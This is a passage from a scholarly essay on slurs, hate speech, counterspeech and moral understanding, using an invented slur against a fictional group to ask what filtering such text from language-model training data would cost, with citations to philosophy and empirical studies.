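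Nunberg also denies that the contempt is part of the word's meaning. As Cepollaro (2015) explains in a summary also called *The Social Life of Slurs*, he holds that a speaker who uses a slur asserts affiliation with a group that disparages the slur's targets. Nunberg warns against testing such theories on invented sentences and offers a real one. The gay playwright Harvey Fierstein said on American television that everybody loves to hate a gay man, using a slur for "gay man". The sentence had no quotation marks or verb such as "say", but the contempt clearly belonged to other people.

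Critics have challenged both accounts' reliance on a polite alternative to the slur. Falbo, in *Slurs, Neutral Counterparts, and What You Could Have Said*, argues that Bolinger and Nunberg overstate its role. Foster, in *Busting the Ghost of Neutral Counterparts*, thinks a slur and its supposed equivalent are related only as loosely as "chick flick" and "romantic comedy", which cover overlapping sets of films. Bolinger considers the extreme case of a language whose only word for a group is contemptuous, and replies that offence would then come from the community's known contempt or from the insulting parts of the word itself, not from a speaker's choice of word. Foster's loosely related pairs are less of a problem for the accounts than this case, because a speaker can reveal contempt by passing over a politer expression even if it isn't an exact equivalent.

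### What the accounts predict

The table shows whether, under each theory, a person wrongs the Dorvans by writing the sentence. Under the prohibition account, the wrong is breaking the ban.

| Account | Ana is a grusk. | Ana is not a grusk. | The candidate said that Ana is a grusk. | The candidate said, "Ana is a grusk." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contempt in the literal meaning (Hom, May) | Yes | No | No | No |
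| Implied or expressed contempt (Williamson, Potts) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Presupposed contempt (Schlenker) | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| Derogating perspective (Camp) | Yes | Yes | Usually | Not normally |
| Prohibited word (Anderson and Lepore) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revealing choice (Bolinger, Nunberg) | Yes | Yes | Often, because the reporter may have chosen the word | Not normally, unless a polite stand-in was available |

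The mother's testimony counts against her only under the prohibition account. Under the others, the word may upset her readers, but she has not demeaned Dorvans.

Slurs also complicate the idea that a filter should look for the writer's stance. A reporter can remain neutral while writing that the candidate said Dorvans are vermin. But if he writes, without quotation marks, that the candidate said Ana is a grusk, four of the six accounts give readers some reason to doubt his neutrality. Quotation marks are generally a poor guide to harm, but around a slur they provide some information about the writer.

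### How offensive people find reported slurs

Carrus and Panzeri tested some of these predictions on 132 Italian undergraduates. The students first rated 32 single words from 1 (not at all offensive) to 7 (extremely offensive), including eight slurs and eight general insults such as "idiot". They then imagined overhearing strangers and rated how offensive each speaker was for saying a sentence that contained one of the words. The average ratings were:

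| Where the word appeared | Slurs | General insults |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4.61 | 4.74 |
| In a question | 4.49 | 4.58 |
| In an "if" clause | 4.34 | 4.86 |
| In an indirect report | 3.83 | 3.63 |
| In a negated sentence | 3.05 | 2.19 |

Neutral terms for the same groups averaged 1.73. If the contempt were part of a slur's literal meaning, questions and "if" clauses should suspend it, but the students judged slurs hardly any less harshly in them. They were somewhat more lenient about slurs in reports, which fits the presupposition view better than the view that a reporter always adds contempt of his own.

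The low rating for negated slurs did not fit any theory that expects the contempt to survive negation. Carrus and Panzeri suspected that some students had taken "He is not a [slur]" to mean "That's no word for him". To check, they asked 100 other students to continue negated sentences. In 33% of the continuations for slurs, the student objected to the word instead of denying that the person belonged to the group. For the slur against gay men, the figure was 47%. A negated slur can therefore be counterspeech, but readers often need the next sentence to tell whether it is.

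Cepollaro, Sulpizio and Bianchi (2019), in *How bad is it to report a slur?*, ran three online studies in Italian, using a design described in *That's what he said* (Bianchi, Cepollaro and Sulpizio, 2018). Participants used the same 1-to-7 scale to rate the offensiveness of slurs, neutral terms and general insults, first alone, then in statements of the form "X is a P", and finally in a comparison between a speaker's own statement and someone else's indirect report of it. On average, participants rated slurs as more offensive than insults when the words stood alone but less offensive in simple statements, perhaps because a slur also conveys information about the person, whereas "jerk" does little except insult. Reporting a statement made it less offensive, but not harmless.

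These studies didn't compare ways of reporting, so *Slurs in quarantine* (Cepollaro, Sulpizio and colleagues, 2024) added direct and mixed quotation. Every form of report was less offensive than the original statement, but still offensive. For slurs, but not for other insults, indirect reports were more offensive than direct quotation. The researchers suggest that speakers use quotation marks to distance themselves from a slur.

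A prohibition that applied equally to every occurrence would not produce this pattern. Anderson and Lepore could say that the ban is weaker for quotations, but people argue more about banning quoted slurs than about banning slurs used as insults, so this looks like an adjustment made to fit the results. The experiments are less decisive about the other accounts. Participants rated offensiveness, and Hom can attribute their ratings to squeamishness. An average of 3.83 could also mean either that most students blamed the reporter a little or that some blamed him fully and others not at all.

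### Reclaimed slurs

Some groups reclaim slurs used against them. Gay people did this with the word that the Q in "LGBTQ" stands for. A Dorvan might write, "We grusks don't give up easily." She is using the slur rather than quoting it, but she isn't demeaning anyone.

*Slur Reclamation* (Jusińska, 2021) compares two explanations of how slurs are reclaimed. Robin Jeshion's is the polysemy view, in which the word acquires a second, non-derogatory meaning. Claudia Bianchi's (2014) is the echoic view, in which members of the targeted group echo the hostile use in a way that makes clear they reject it, much as an ironic speaker echoes a claim to ridicule it. Jusińska uses the histories of two reclaimed words to argue that both views are partly right, because the meaning does change and echoing helps to explain how.

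Bolinger explains reclamation as dilution of the signal. Among the 1,000 imaginary speakers, suppose that Dorvans and their friends take up "grusk" until 450 of the 900 who don't despise Dorvans say it. Then only 50 of the 500 people who use the word despise Dorvans. This is 10%, the same as in the whole population, so the word on its own no longer indicates whether a speaker despises them.

A reclaimed slur can still do harm, depending on who uses it. Bolinger notes that a reclaimed word warrants deep offence when a speaker clearly intends it as abuse, and Antony makes a similar point about reclaimed words that people go on using as slurs. A filter would need to know something about the writer to tell abusive uses from reclaimed ones. That may be easy on a signed blog, but an anonymous six-word post may give no clue.

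### A reader that takes no offence

Pretraining adjusts the numbers inside a model, and nothing in that process can feel insulted. But people, such as the annotators who label examples for toxicity classifiers, do read some of the text, and it can distress them. Their distress is a reason to warn them and limit what they see, but not a reason to keep the text from the model.

The prohibition account is much weaker here, because the ban matters to nobody in the process. Blocklists resemble this account more than any other, since they treat every occurrence of a word alike, but the account gives little reason to apply them to text that only a machine will read.

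The neighbour's post is derogatory whoever reads it, according to theories that locate contempt in what a slur conveys. *No Harm, Still Foul* agrees, arguing that slurring is wrong independently of its effects on an audience. But the neighbour committed that wrong when he wrote the post. Leaving the post out of the training data doesn't undo it, and a developer who copies the post along with three billion other pages isn't calling anyone a grusk. To justify filtering, a developer has to point to what the model may do after training.

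Camp's account suggests examining which perspective a text trains a model to imitate. The neighbour's post and the mother's testimony contain the same slur, but they continue very different lines of thought. To predict what comes next, a model has to learn what someone with the neighbour's perspective would say in the first case and what the mother would say in the second. Experiments would be needed to show whether learning to imitate a perspective makes a model more likely to adopt it.

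Bolinger's account bears most directly on training because it concerns associations between words and attitudes, which language models learn. A blocklist that catches "grusk" but misses "gru5k" would remove the dictionary entry, the testimony and the Dorvans' own jokes, but keep posts by people who disguised the word to get past moderators. The model would then learn the word mainly from hostile posts. A more thorough filter would remove every use of the word, and the model, like the newcomer, would not learn that it is an insult. If asked to polish a speech about "our grusk problem", such a model might correct the punctuation without flagging the slur.

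### When the model speaks

Once a model produces text for people, offence becomes possible again. A Dorvan who asks for a recipe and receives a slur may be hurt whether or not the model has any attitude towards Dorvans. Whether the model has derogated anyone is less clear. On Hom's account, the sentence is demeaning whatever produced it. For Davis and McCready, derogation depends on inferences about a speaker's attitudes, and a reader may doubt that a model has any. In that case, the model would cause offence without derogating anyone, the reverse of what happens with the card players.

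Responsibility may fall on people instead. Bolinger observes that when audiences object to a slur in a film, they blame whoever decided to include it, not the actor who says it. Most of the blame belongs to the user if they instruct a model to write abuse, and to the developer if the model produces a slur unprompted. Pleading ignorance might not help, since people hold speakers responsible when they should have known better. A developer who had deliberately removed every page explaining the word would be poorly placed to argue that the model lacked the information.

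Even careful quotation might do harm if a model repeats a slur in thousands of conversations. Moreno and Pérez-Navarro (2021), in *Beyond the Conversation*, argue that the danger of slurs extends to occurrences that aren't derogatory. Zeman (2025), in *The harms of non-derogatory uses of slurs and the Potential Normalization Argument*, examines the related worry that harmless uses may help make harmful ones seem normal. These concerns are a reason for a model to write "a slur for Dorvans" when the exact word adds nothing. They are a much weaker reason to remove the mother's testimony from the training data, because a model can learn what a word means without repeating it.

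Sometimes the exact word does matter. If a court asks a model to translate the mother's statement, replacing "Grusks out" with "Dorvans out" would misreport the evidence. The translation has to convey that the people at her door used a slur, and a model can do that only if it has learned that "grusk" is one.

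## What reports, testimony and counterspeech do

The words "Grusks out" were an order to leave when they appeared on the family's door, and in court they are evidence of what the neighbours did. The philosopher J. L. Austin argued in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that people use language to act as well as to describe, for instance when they promise, threaten or forbid. If harmful speech is a kind of action, someone who records or answers it may be doing something different, even if they use many of the same words.

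### How speech can constitute harm

Speech causes harm when it changes what people believe or want and they act accordingly. If a newspaper falsely reports that Dorvans spread disease and an employer stops hiring them, the harm comes later, through the employer's decision. Some philosophers argue that speech can also constitute harm, meaning that saying the words is itself the harm. *Beyond Speech Acts* (McGowan, 2022) explains this in terms of norms (permissions and obligations). When a boss tells an employee "you're fired", the words end the job and the employee's permission to stay in the building. Likewise, a mayor who announces that Dorvans may not use the public baths excludes them by saying so.

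Rae Langton used this idea in *Speech acts and unspeakable acts* (1993) to defend the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon's claim that pornography subordinates women. As Simpson (2013) explains in *Un-ringing the Bell*, Langton treats subordination as partly a verdict that ranks women below men and partly a ruling on how others may treat them. A tennis umpire's call of "fault" is a similar act. But the same call from a spectator doesn't count, and it is unclear why a pornographer would have authority like the umpire's.

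McGowan sees the same problem with everyday hate speech. She imagines a young man who steps towards an Asian woman in the street, blames "your virus" for losing him his job and tells her to go back where she belongs. Some theorists argue that he has unofficial authority, which might come from a long history of racism or from bystanders who fail to object. McGowan doubts these arguments. She adds that he doesn't seem to intend to make a rule, and that the woman doesn't take him to be making one.

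McGowan's own explanation starts from ordinary conversation. What people can sensibly say next depends on what they have already said and taken for granted. The philosopher David Lewis called this running record the conversational score. In her example, McGowan is chatting with a neighbour about his dog Logan when she mentions that her own dog, Braun, is afraid to be alone in the house. From then on "the dog" means Braun, and anyone who uses it for Logan will cause confusion. She has changed a small rule of the conversation without meaning to and without any special authority.

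McGowan thinks sexist and racist remarks change rules in the same way. In an example from 2009, John asks Steve, a fellow factory worker, how his evening went. Steve boasts of having had sex with a woman he calls a "bitch", and John asks with a smile whether she has a sister. McGowan compares Steve's remark to a sign announcing that people may treat women as second-class citizens here and now. Steve didn't create the wider system that ranks men above women, but he applies it in this workplace.

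Simpson is sympathetic but finds a gap in the argument. Lewis showed that conversations adjust easily to what people say, but it doesn't follow that people's conduct adjusts too. McGowan answers that speaking and acting are both moves in the same system of oppression. Simpson wants evidence for this, and cites studies in which a single slur or allusion to a stereotype led listeners to think less of people in the targeted group. He also doubts that a general feature of conversation can explain oppression by itself. A vice-chancellor who says the history department hired "three beanpoles" expresses scorn by the same linguistic means as one who says philosophy hired "three broads", but society doesn't usually oppress people for being slim.

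Some language also makes people readier to commit violence. In *Genocidal Language Games* (2012), the philosopher Lynne Tirrell examines derogatory words that were common in Rwanda before the 1994 genocide of the Tutsi, including *inyenzi* ("cockroach") and *inzoka* ("snake"). Tirrell calls such terms "action-engendering" because they license behaviour as well as speech. People ordinarily kill cockroaches and snakes without hesitation, so speakers who used these names implied that listeners might kill the people so named. Calling people "vermin" has the same implication. A historian of the genocide has to print these words, but printing them doesn't give anyone permission to kill.

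### Answering an insult

In 1927 the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that, if there is time for discussion, the remedy for harmful speech is "more speech, not enforced silence". The obvious form of counterspeech is denial, but a denial can leave a stereotype unchallenged. Caponetto and Cepollaro (2023), in *The Philosophy of Counter Language*, imagine three friends who see a woman they know in a large SUV. If John says that women can't drive, Arthur can cite research to the contrary. But if John says only that she'll no doubt have her husband park it, and Arthur replies "I don't think so", the stereotype remains, because Arthur might mean that she drives very well for a woman.

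Assumptions that nobody challenges tend to become taken for granted. In the summary of her lectures in Stockholm University's *Wedberg Lectures 2022*, Langton emphasises that hearers contribute to this by staying silent. In "Blocking as Counter-Speech" (2018), she describes how a hearer can interrupt the process with a phrase such as "Wait a minute". Caponetto and Cepollaro explain that blocking usually involves stating the hidden assumption and then rejecting it. In one example, Arthur asks John, "Are you assuming she can't park it because she's a woman?" and then rejects that assumption. Even if John wins the argument, the block has partly succeeded because he has had to defend the stereotype openly.

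A filter that scores messages separately might keep a message that implies an insult and remove the reply that questions it. "Would you let a Dorvan near your kitchen?" contains no explicit insult, but the reply "Are you saying Dorvans are dirty?" puts the insult into words.

Caponetto and Cepollaro also describe a less confrontational method, bending, in which the hearer pretends to have understood something harmless. Arthur might agree with John that the woman should let her husband park, because her husband is so bad at it and needs the practice. John can then play along or state his prejudice openly, which many people are reluctant to do. Arthur's reply contains little that a filter would flag, but a reader who saw it on its own wouldn't recognise it as counterspeech.

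### Whether repeating an insult spreads it

McGowan compares correcting a sexist remark to trying to "unring a bell". Simpson attributes the difficulty to associations. If a blogger spreads a false rumour about a pop singer, people who deny it still mention it together with the singer, so the two remain linked in listeners' minds. Rejecting a sexist stereotype may strengthen it in the same way. Caponetto and Cepollaro see this danger in blocking too, and cite research suggesting that people more readily believe and act on associations that come easily to mind.

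Opponents of a slogan can also make it more visible. *Vectors for Counterspeech on Twitter* (Wright, Ruths and colleagues, 2017) describes the hashtag #KillAllMuslims, which trended after the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in January 2015. Critics quickly took it over, and users shared one of their posts more than 10,000 times. But every objection that included the hashtag added to its use, and thousands of people could hardly avoid seeing a call for mass murder among the popular topics.

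Maxime Lepoutre (2019) recommends positive counterspeech, which asserts something true that is incompatible with a falsehood, without repeating the falsehood to deny it. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a reply to a post accusing immigrants of stealing the country's resources praises the skills immigrants bring and says the health service could not function without them. A friend of the Dorvans might write that Dorvans have run the town's hospital for forty years. This avoids the word "vermin", but it doesn't explain what is wrong with calling people vermin, and it could suggest that Dorvans deserve respect only because they are useful.

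The case against repeating harmful speech is weaker than it looks. Simpson knew of no study that had tested whether such associations are harder to remove than to create. Silence won't make people forget an insult they have already heard, and on Langton's account it helps the insult become acceptable. Some purposes also require the exact words. Canada took more than a decade to decide whether to deport Léon Mugesera to Rwanda, where he faced prosecution for a speech that allegedly incited genocide. The precise meaning of his Kinyarwanda terms and concerns about their French translation were crucial to the decision (Fletcher 2014, *Words That Can Kill*), so a summary that called the speech "inflammatory" would have been little use.

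The same considerations arise in a dispute about teaching. In "The New Taboo" (2021), the law professors Randall Kennedy and Eugene Volokh defend teachers who quote slurs accurately from court cases, historical documents or literature, on the ground that mentioning a slur is different from using it. A law teacher who reads "Grusks out" aloud from the judgment in the mother's case lets students consider the evidence as the court did.

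One objection, from Bolinger's account of slurs, is that a teacher who says the full word when she could use a familiar stand-in may reveal insensitivity. McGowan also complains that "more speech" leaves the targets of hatred to answer it, and a Dorvan student would face a similar problem if she had to challenge the person who marks her exams. These are good reasons for a teacher to consider using a stand-in, but they don't justify removing the judgment from the law library, where students can read it when they need it, and training data resembles the library more than the lecture.

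### Whether counterspeech works

The evidence on whether counterspeech reduces hatred is mixed. Chung and colleagues reviewed 100 papers and found that differences in method made success hard to compare. In one study, empathetic replies consistently reduced hate speech, but only slightly. In another study, of political conversations on German Twitter, organised groups had some success, but replies from individuals could lead to more hate. Correcting false claims worked differently on different people. One experiment found that it made participants more willing to see violence as legitimate, while another found that it supported the targets of abuse and kept them from hating in return.

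Wright and colleagues looked for cases where counterspeech succeeded, mostly in news reports. In one case, a Twitter user marked Martin Luther King Day by vowing to use a racial slur as often as possible. An activist answered with quotations from King and a sympathetic remark about the user's mother. The user sent many racist messages, then suddenly wrote, "you're so nice and I'm so sorry". The case is encouraging, but a search for successes can't show how often such replies fail.

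More recently, *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 ways of having language models reply to toxic Reddit comments. Human raters found some replies more persuasive when the model had seen the conversation and the user's earlier comments, but several other kinds of tailoring made the replies worse. These ratings measure how persuasive a reply seems, which may differ from its effect on the person who receives it. The paper also describes a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which tailored replies could increase toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts.

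McGowan cites studies finding that people seldom answer hate speech in public places, partly because they fear for their safety. If people are similarly reluctant online, a collection of forum posts will contain many insults that nobody objected to, even before a filter removes any replies.

### Quotation as cover and counterspeech as harassment

People can exploit the allowance that readers make for quotation. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* describes an Instagram rule that may allow users to share hate speech to challenge it or raise awareness, if they make that intent clear. A hostile user could post a new anti-Dorvan saying every morning under the heading "Look what people are saying!" The same survey of platform rules and detection programs concludes that the programs can't reliably infer intent from short texts. One classifier, ToxicBERT,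 treated a figurative threat to kill someone over dirty dishes as a real one.

Context can expose the pretence. Miranda Oshige McGowan argues in *Certain Illusions about Speech* (2002), a study of harassment law, that whether words or images at work should support a complaint depends less on their content than on the setting. A platform can check an account's history, but a training filter often has only the page. It may not need evidence of motive, though, because a page that lists forty anti-Dorvan sayings without explanation or objection adds little to the sayings themselves, whether its compiler was malicious or careless.

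Counterspeech can also turn into harassment. Wright and colleagues describe a man who wrongly thought Nina Davuluri was an Arab and was outraged that she had become Miss America. Other users corrected him and called him a racist, he apologised to her, and the controversy soon subsided. In other cases, huge numbers of angry users overwhelmed one person, and some contacted the person's employer to demand their dismissal. Wright and colleagues call this "online mob justice" and suspect that it may only harden its targets' views.

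A filter can't always identify harmful speech from the writer's stance towards an insult. "Anyone who calls Dorvans vermin should be drowned" opposes the insult but threatens the people who say it. A filter would have to consider everything the writer is doing, including any harm to other people.

### What each kind of text adds

News reports, testimony, scholarship, fiction and counterspeech have different purposes. They can also contain different moral information, meaning facts and reasons that help a reader judge why something was wrong.

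| Kind of text | Purpose | What it can add to the insult |
|---|---|---|
| News report | To tell people what happened | Who said it, to whom, and what followed, such as the four arrests |
| Testimony | To put an experience on record and have others believe it | What it was like to find the words on the door |
| Scholarship | To explain | Where the insult came from and how people have used it |
| Fiction | To let readers imagine other lives | How the neighbour excused himself and what he failed to notice |
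| Counterspeech | To oppose | Reasons to reject the insult, and evidence that some people do |

A report is a poor substitute for testimony. Lynn and Canning, in *Additions, Omissions, and Transformations in Institutional 'Retellings' of Domestic Violence*, studied the forms British police officers use to present such cases to prosecutors. They argue that the officers' wording can steer prosecutors towards a caution and make convictions less likely. An officer who wrote "offensive graffiti, no injuries" after visiting the mother would be accurate but leave out the newborn child and the order to leave. Quotation can preserve some of what a summary loses. Trinch, in *Disappearing Discourse*, examines how women's affidavits about domestic violence represent verbal abuse. Byrman and Byrman (2018), in *In evidence*, study how direct quotation in police interview reports conveys a statement's value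 as evidence.

Scholars can find patterns that no single speaker or victim could see. *Ethnopopulism and genocidal eliminationism* uses transcripts of broadcasts from the months before the Rwandan genocide. It argues that the broadcasts made exterminating the Tutsi seem thinkable and even necessary, and that this ideology was an extreme extension of more ordinary talk about an "enemy within". A reader of one broadcast would learn whom the speaker hated, but not how that hatred grew out of familiar political language.

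A novelist can show the neighbour's excuses alongside the family's fear, although neither household knows what the other is thinking. Showing both doesn't guarantee a good result, since another novelist might make the neighbour a hero.

Counterspeech varies most in the reasons it contains. In one example from Chung and colleagues, the reply cites studies showing that migrants generally pay more into public finances than they take out, which is a reason to reject the accusation it answers. Another reply says only that racist slurs are unacceptable, and a third warns the writer of the hate speech that the police will knock on their door. Someone who read only warnings like the third would learn that insulting immigrants is risky, but not why it is wrong.

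## Whether moral understanding needs knowledge of wrongdoing

Moral understanding means grasping why something is right or wrong, well enough to explain it and judge new cases. A child who has only been told that nobody may call Dorvans vermin knows that the insult is wrong, but she may see nothing wrong with "Dorvans breed like rats" because she hasn't learned why the first insult is wrong. If people gain moral understanding partly by reading about wrongs, a list of rules is a poor substitute for the news reports and memoirs that a filter removes.

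### Knowing a verdict and understanding it

The philosopher Alison Hills set out an influential account of moral understanding in a 2009 article, "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology", and restated it in *Moral Testimony* (2013). She defines it by six abilities. In the example of the neighbours who painted "Grusks out" on the family's door, the claim is that they wronged the family, and the reason is that they were trying to drive people from their home for being Dorvan. Someone who understands why the claim is true can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reason and supply the reason when given the conclusion. She can also do these last two things in similar cases. If the neighbours had instead played loud music every night until the Dorvans moved away, she could work out that they had done much the same wrong,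 even though they wrote nothing.

Hills contrasts this with accepting a verdict on someone's word. In an example from the 2009 article, Mary, who has thought a lot about vegetarianism, tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. If Mary is right and Eleanor believes her, Eleanor knows that eating meat is wrong and even knows why. But she can't say what follows for fish, or for animals kept in better conditions. Hills compares understanding to practical skills such as riding a bicycle, which people learn by practice and can rarely learn from being told.

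People without moral understanding can still act rightly. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told him to does the right thing, though not for the reason that makes it right. Hills also accepts that some people should defer to others. She cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism and racism but recognises only blatant cases. Even after his friends explain a subtler case, he can't apply the lesson to the next one, so he does better to trust their judgement.

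Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, denies that understanding differs in kind from knowledge. On this view, Eleanor simply knows less than Mary. She may have no idea how farms keep and slaughter animals, so she can't tell what makes the farms cruel, but she would understand if she learned enough. For Sliwa, moral understanding is the ability to acquire moral knowledge, whether by reasoning, perception or experience. Sliwa gives the example of Julie, who is kind and reliably does the right thing because she notices what matters. When asked to explain herself, Julie can only say "it would be unkind not to help". Sliwa also quotes George Orwell's account of walking behind a condemned man in Burma. When the prisoner stepped aside to avoid a puddle, Orwell saw for the first time, without inferring it, what it means to kill a healthy, conscious person.

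A defender of Hills can reply that Julie is good without having much understanding, and that someone who can't explain herself makes a poor adviser. Sliwa thinks Julie could advise people well by asking questions. A friend who dreads a family reunion might realise, while answering her, how to calm a quarrelsome relative without upsetting everyone else. This disagreement affects how researchers should test a model, because Julie would do badly on a test of explanations. It matters less to the choice of training data, because repeating the verdict to Eleanor won't help her whether she lacks practice or facts, while descriptions of farms might.

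Most people know of Orwell's puddle from his essay, so writing can convey some of such an experience. Vanello (2025) argues in *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* that people who have suffered a serious wrong also have a distinctive understanding of it that reading cannot fully convey, because they must make sense of their own lives as people who were wronged. A historian can explain how widespread antisemitism led to the Holocaust, but only a survivor can speak from experience about living with it afterwards. Lidal Dror stresses instead that the features that make oppression wrong, such as unequal treatment, are largely objective, so people who have not suffered it can learn to recognise them. Vanello accepts much of this and adds that outsiders have a duty to seek such knowledge. On either view, the mother's testimony is worth reading, although reading it is not the same as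 living through what she did.

### Plato, Milton and Mill on exposure to evil

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates compares doctors with judges. He says a doctor benefits from having had many illnesses, because he treats bodies with his mind, which bodily illness needn't harm. A judge governs other souls with his own soul, which a career of wrongdoing would ruin. People with a good upbringing are easy to deceive when they are young, because they have nothing in themselves like a criminal's motives. The good judge is therefore an old man who learned about injustice late, by studying it in others. A crook who thinks himself shrewd does well among other crooks but misjudges honest people, because he has no pattern of honesty in himself to compare them with.

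Plato thus supports description without participation. His judge must know a great deal about injustice but never have practised it, and must develop a good character before learning about evil. Plato's confidence that a virtuous person can come to understand vice from a distance is open to doubt. In a note to the passage, the translator Paul Shorey quotes the novelist George Eliot, who thought that the higher nature learns to comprehend the lower only "by a good deal of hard experience".

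The poet John Milton's *Areopagitica* (1644) attacked an order of the English Parliament that required a licence for every book. Milton argued that good and evil grow so closely together that people know good by way of evil. He refused to praise "a fugitive and cloistered virtue" that never meets its adversary, and he held that people become pure by being tested by what opposes virtue. He thought reading was the safest way to explore sin and falsehood.

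Milton also answered the objection that bad books spread infection. A censor who took it seriously would have to ban speech about harm too, including the Bible, which reports blasphemy, and the Church Fathers, who describe the heresies they refute. But Milton conceded that bad books can mislead even an expert. The theologian Arminius changed his views after reading a tract he had set out to refute. Milton also thought it reasonable to urge children to avoid dangerous books, because they lack the skill to use them well, but he denied that licensing could keep the books from them.

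Much of Milton's argument concerns merit, since resisting a temptation is no achievement for someone who has never felt one. That part doesn't apply to pretraining, where a model has no virtue to test and can't choose to abstain. In this respect, the model is more like Milton's children than his judicious adult reader. His claim about knowledge does apply. Milton wanted readers to see vice "with all her baits and seeming pleasures", and someone who has never seen what makes vice tempting will have trouble recognising the temptation.

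John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even a true opinion becomes "a dead dogma" if nobody contests it, because people go on repeating the words and forget what they mean. He thought this had happened to most Christians of his day, who sincerely honoured the saying that the poor are blessed but hardly ever acted on it. He also argued that a person who can't answer the other side has no ground for preferring his own. Mill wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who believed them and defended them in earnest, because he thought a teacher's summary wasn't enough. He exempted geometry, where there is nothing to say for the wrong side.

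Plato's judge could learn about the rally from a good historian, but Mill would also want him to hear the candidate. Mill's argument protects some harmful speech much better than the rest. "Dorvans are vermin" gives no reasons, so a filter that deletes a thousand copies of it removes no argument. A pamphlet that uses crime figures to argue for expelling Dorvans does give reasons, and a reader who has never met them may not see where they go wrong. However, the pamphlet may also do more damage than the insult, because it is more likely to persuade.

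Mill himself offers an alternative to hearing from real believers. Where an important truth has no opponents, he wants people to invent them and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could find. A historian's fair reconstruction of the case for expulsion, quoting the pamphlet at length, might then serve almost as well as the pamphlet itself. Mill also discusses the Catholic practice of letting trusted clergy read heretical books to answer them, while ordinary believers needed special permission. A developer could copy this arrangement by training a separate safety classifier on propaganda and keeping the propaganda out of the main model's training data. The drawback is that users talk to the main model, and some of them will ask it what is wrong with the pamphlet.

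### A reader who has never read about lynching

A reader could know the rule against murder without ever having read about lynching. In the decades after the American Civil War, mobs lynched thousands of black people. They killed without trial, often in front of crowds, and photographers sold pictures of some of the killings as postcards. Courts rarely punished anyone for it. The table covers each of Hills's six abilities in turn.

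| Ability | What the reader can still do | What she is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone's explanation | Accept that the mob killed a man and that this was wrong | Why it mattered that the mob left his body where black families would see it |
| Explain in her own words | Say that it was murder | How it differed from a killing during a robbery |
| Draw the conclusion from the reasons | Condemn the killing when an account describes it plainly | The same killing in a report that "citizens carried out the sentence" |
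| Judge an altered case | Condemn other killings by mobs | A noose on a black worker's desk, where nobody has died |
| Supply the reasons for a verdict | Mention the victim's death | The missing trial and the threat to every other black person in town |
| Supply the reasons in an altered case | Guess that selling the photographs was disrespectful to the dead | That buyers were celebrating the killing and helping to spread the threat |

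A reader who knows only the rule against murder would still recognize that a plain case of murder is wrong. Her understanding suffers most when the wrong has an official-sounding name or is something other than a death. She is also easier to mislead. Defenders of lynching often said that mobs were punishing rapists, and she might take this for rough justice. The journalist Ida B. Wells began to investigate lynching after a Memphis mob killed her friend Thomas Moss and two other men in 1892. Their grocery had been taking customers from a white-owned shop. Someone who has read about the case has a reason to ask what else a mob might want, and she has learned this without joining a mob or even reading its propaganda.

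On Sliwa's account, knowing more of the relevant facts is part of understanding better, so the reader's lack of facts limits her moral understanding even if she doesn't lack moral insight. Anyone who wants her opinion can supply the missing facts, but only if they know which facts matter. A new employee from abroad who finds a knotted rope on a colleague's desk may ask her whether to report it without mentioning the history behind it, because he doesn't know that history either.

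Reading about other wrongs would make up some of the loss. Someone who knows how mobs attacked Jews in the Russian Empire would recognise much of what happened in Memphis. Removing every account of one atrocity would therefore probably do less harm than removing accounts of mob violence in general. A filter that removes text for violent or abusive words, whatever the subject, comes closer to doing the second.

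### Testing for it in a language model

Researchers can test for these abilities without deciding whether a model understands anything as a person does. Hills's list consists largely of things a test can check, such as whether a model explains a verdict or judges an altered case correctly. A test can't establish that the model grasps the reasons or has knowledge in Sliwa's sense, which is a mental state. Researchers can accept this limit when comparing models trained on different text, because they only need to measure differences in performance.

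Toxicity detection is the least demanding test, and a model can do well on it by recognising words. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, observe that a model may reject "shoot those immigrants" but accept "let's donate a boat for them to go home", although both express hostility to immigrants. Such a model has the same weakness as Peter. Chen and colleagues also distinguish correcting a moral error from diagnosing it. A model that deletes "vermin" from a speech has corrected it in one sense, and a program that measures toxicity by explicit words will score the speech as less toxic, even if it still calls for expelling the Dorvans.

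Chen and colleagues taught small models diagnosis by training them on a series of questions about a reply. The questions cover what actions the reply mentions or implies, what consequences those have, which moral concerns they affect, and why the reply is therefore acceptable or not. Chen and colleagues report that this improved both diagnosis and correction, including on kinds of task that the models had not trained on. But they had an existing language model write the training explanations after telling it the correct judgement. In Hills's terms, it supplied reasons for a verdict it already had. Such explanations may be rationalisations, and writing them is different from using reasons to reach a verdict.

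Moral judgement benchmarks test a model's verdicts on short scenarios and mostly ignore its explanations. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, along with 51,776 judgements from other users. They put each dilemma to a model as many times as people had judged it. The models' share of "acceptable" verdicts was close to the human share when nearly everybody agreed, but when people were about evenly divided, the share from GPT models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points.

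Russo and colleagues also collected the reasons that models and people gave for their verdicts. Ten values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values models mentioned, while the ten most common human values made up 35.2%. This difference is limited evidence of shallow reasoning, because one model answering thirty times is bound to repeat itself more than thirty strangers do, and counting values doesn't show whether they support the verdict. Hills's account also requires the claim that someone understands to be true, and agreement with Reddit users doesn't establish that. Models may also remember the posts, since they train on a great deal of Reddit. The researchers reworded every post and kept only the 7.2% that a model never identified as coming from the forum.

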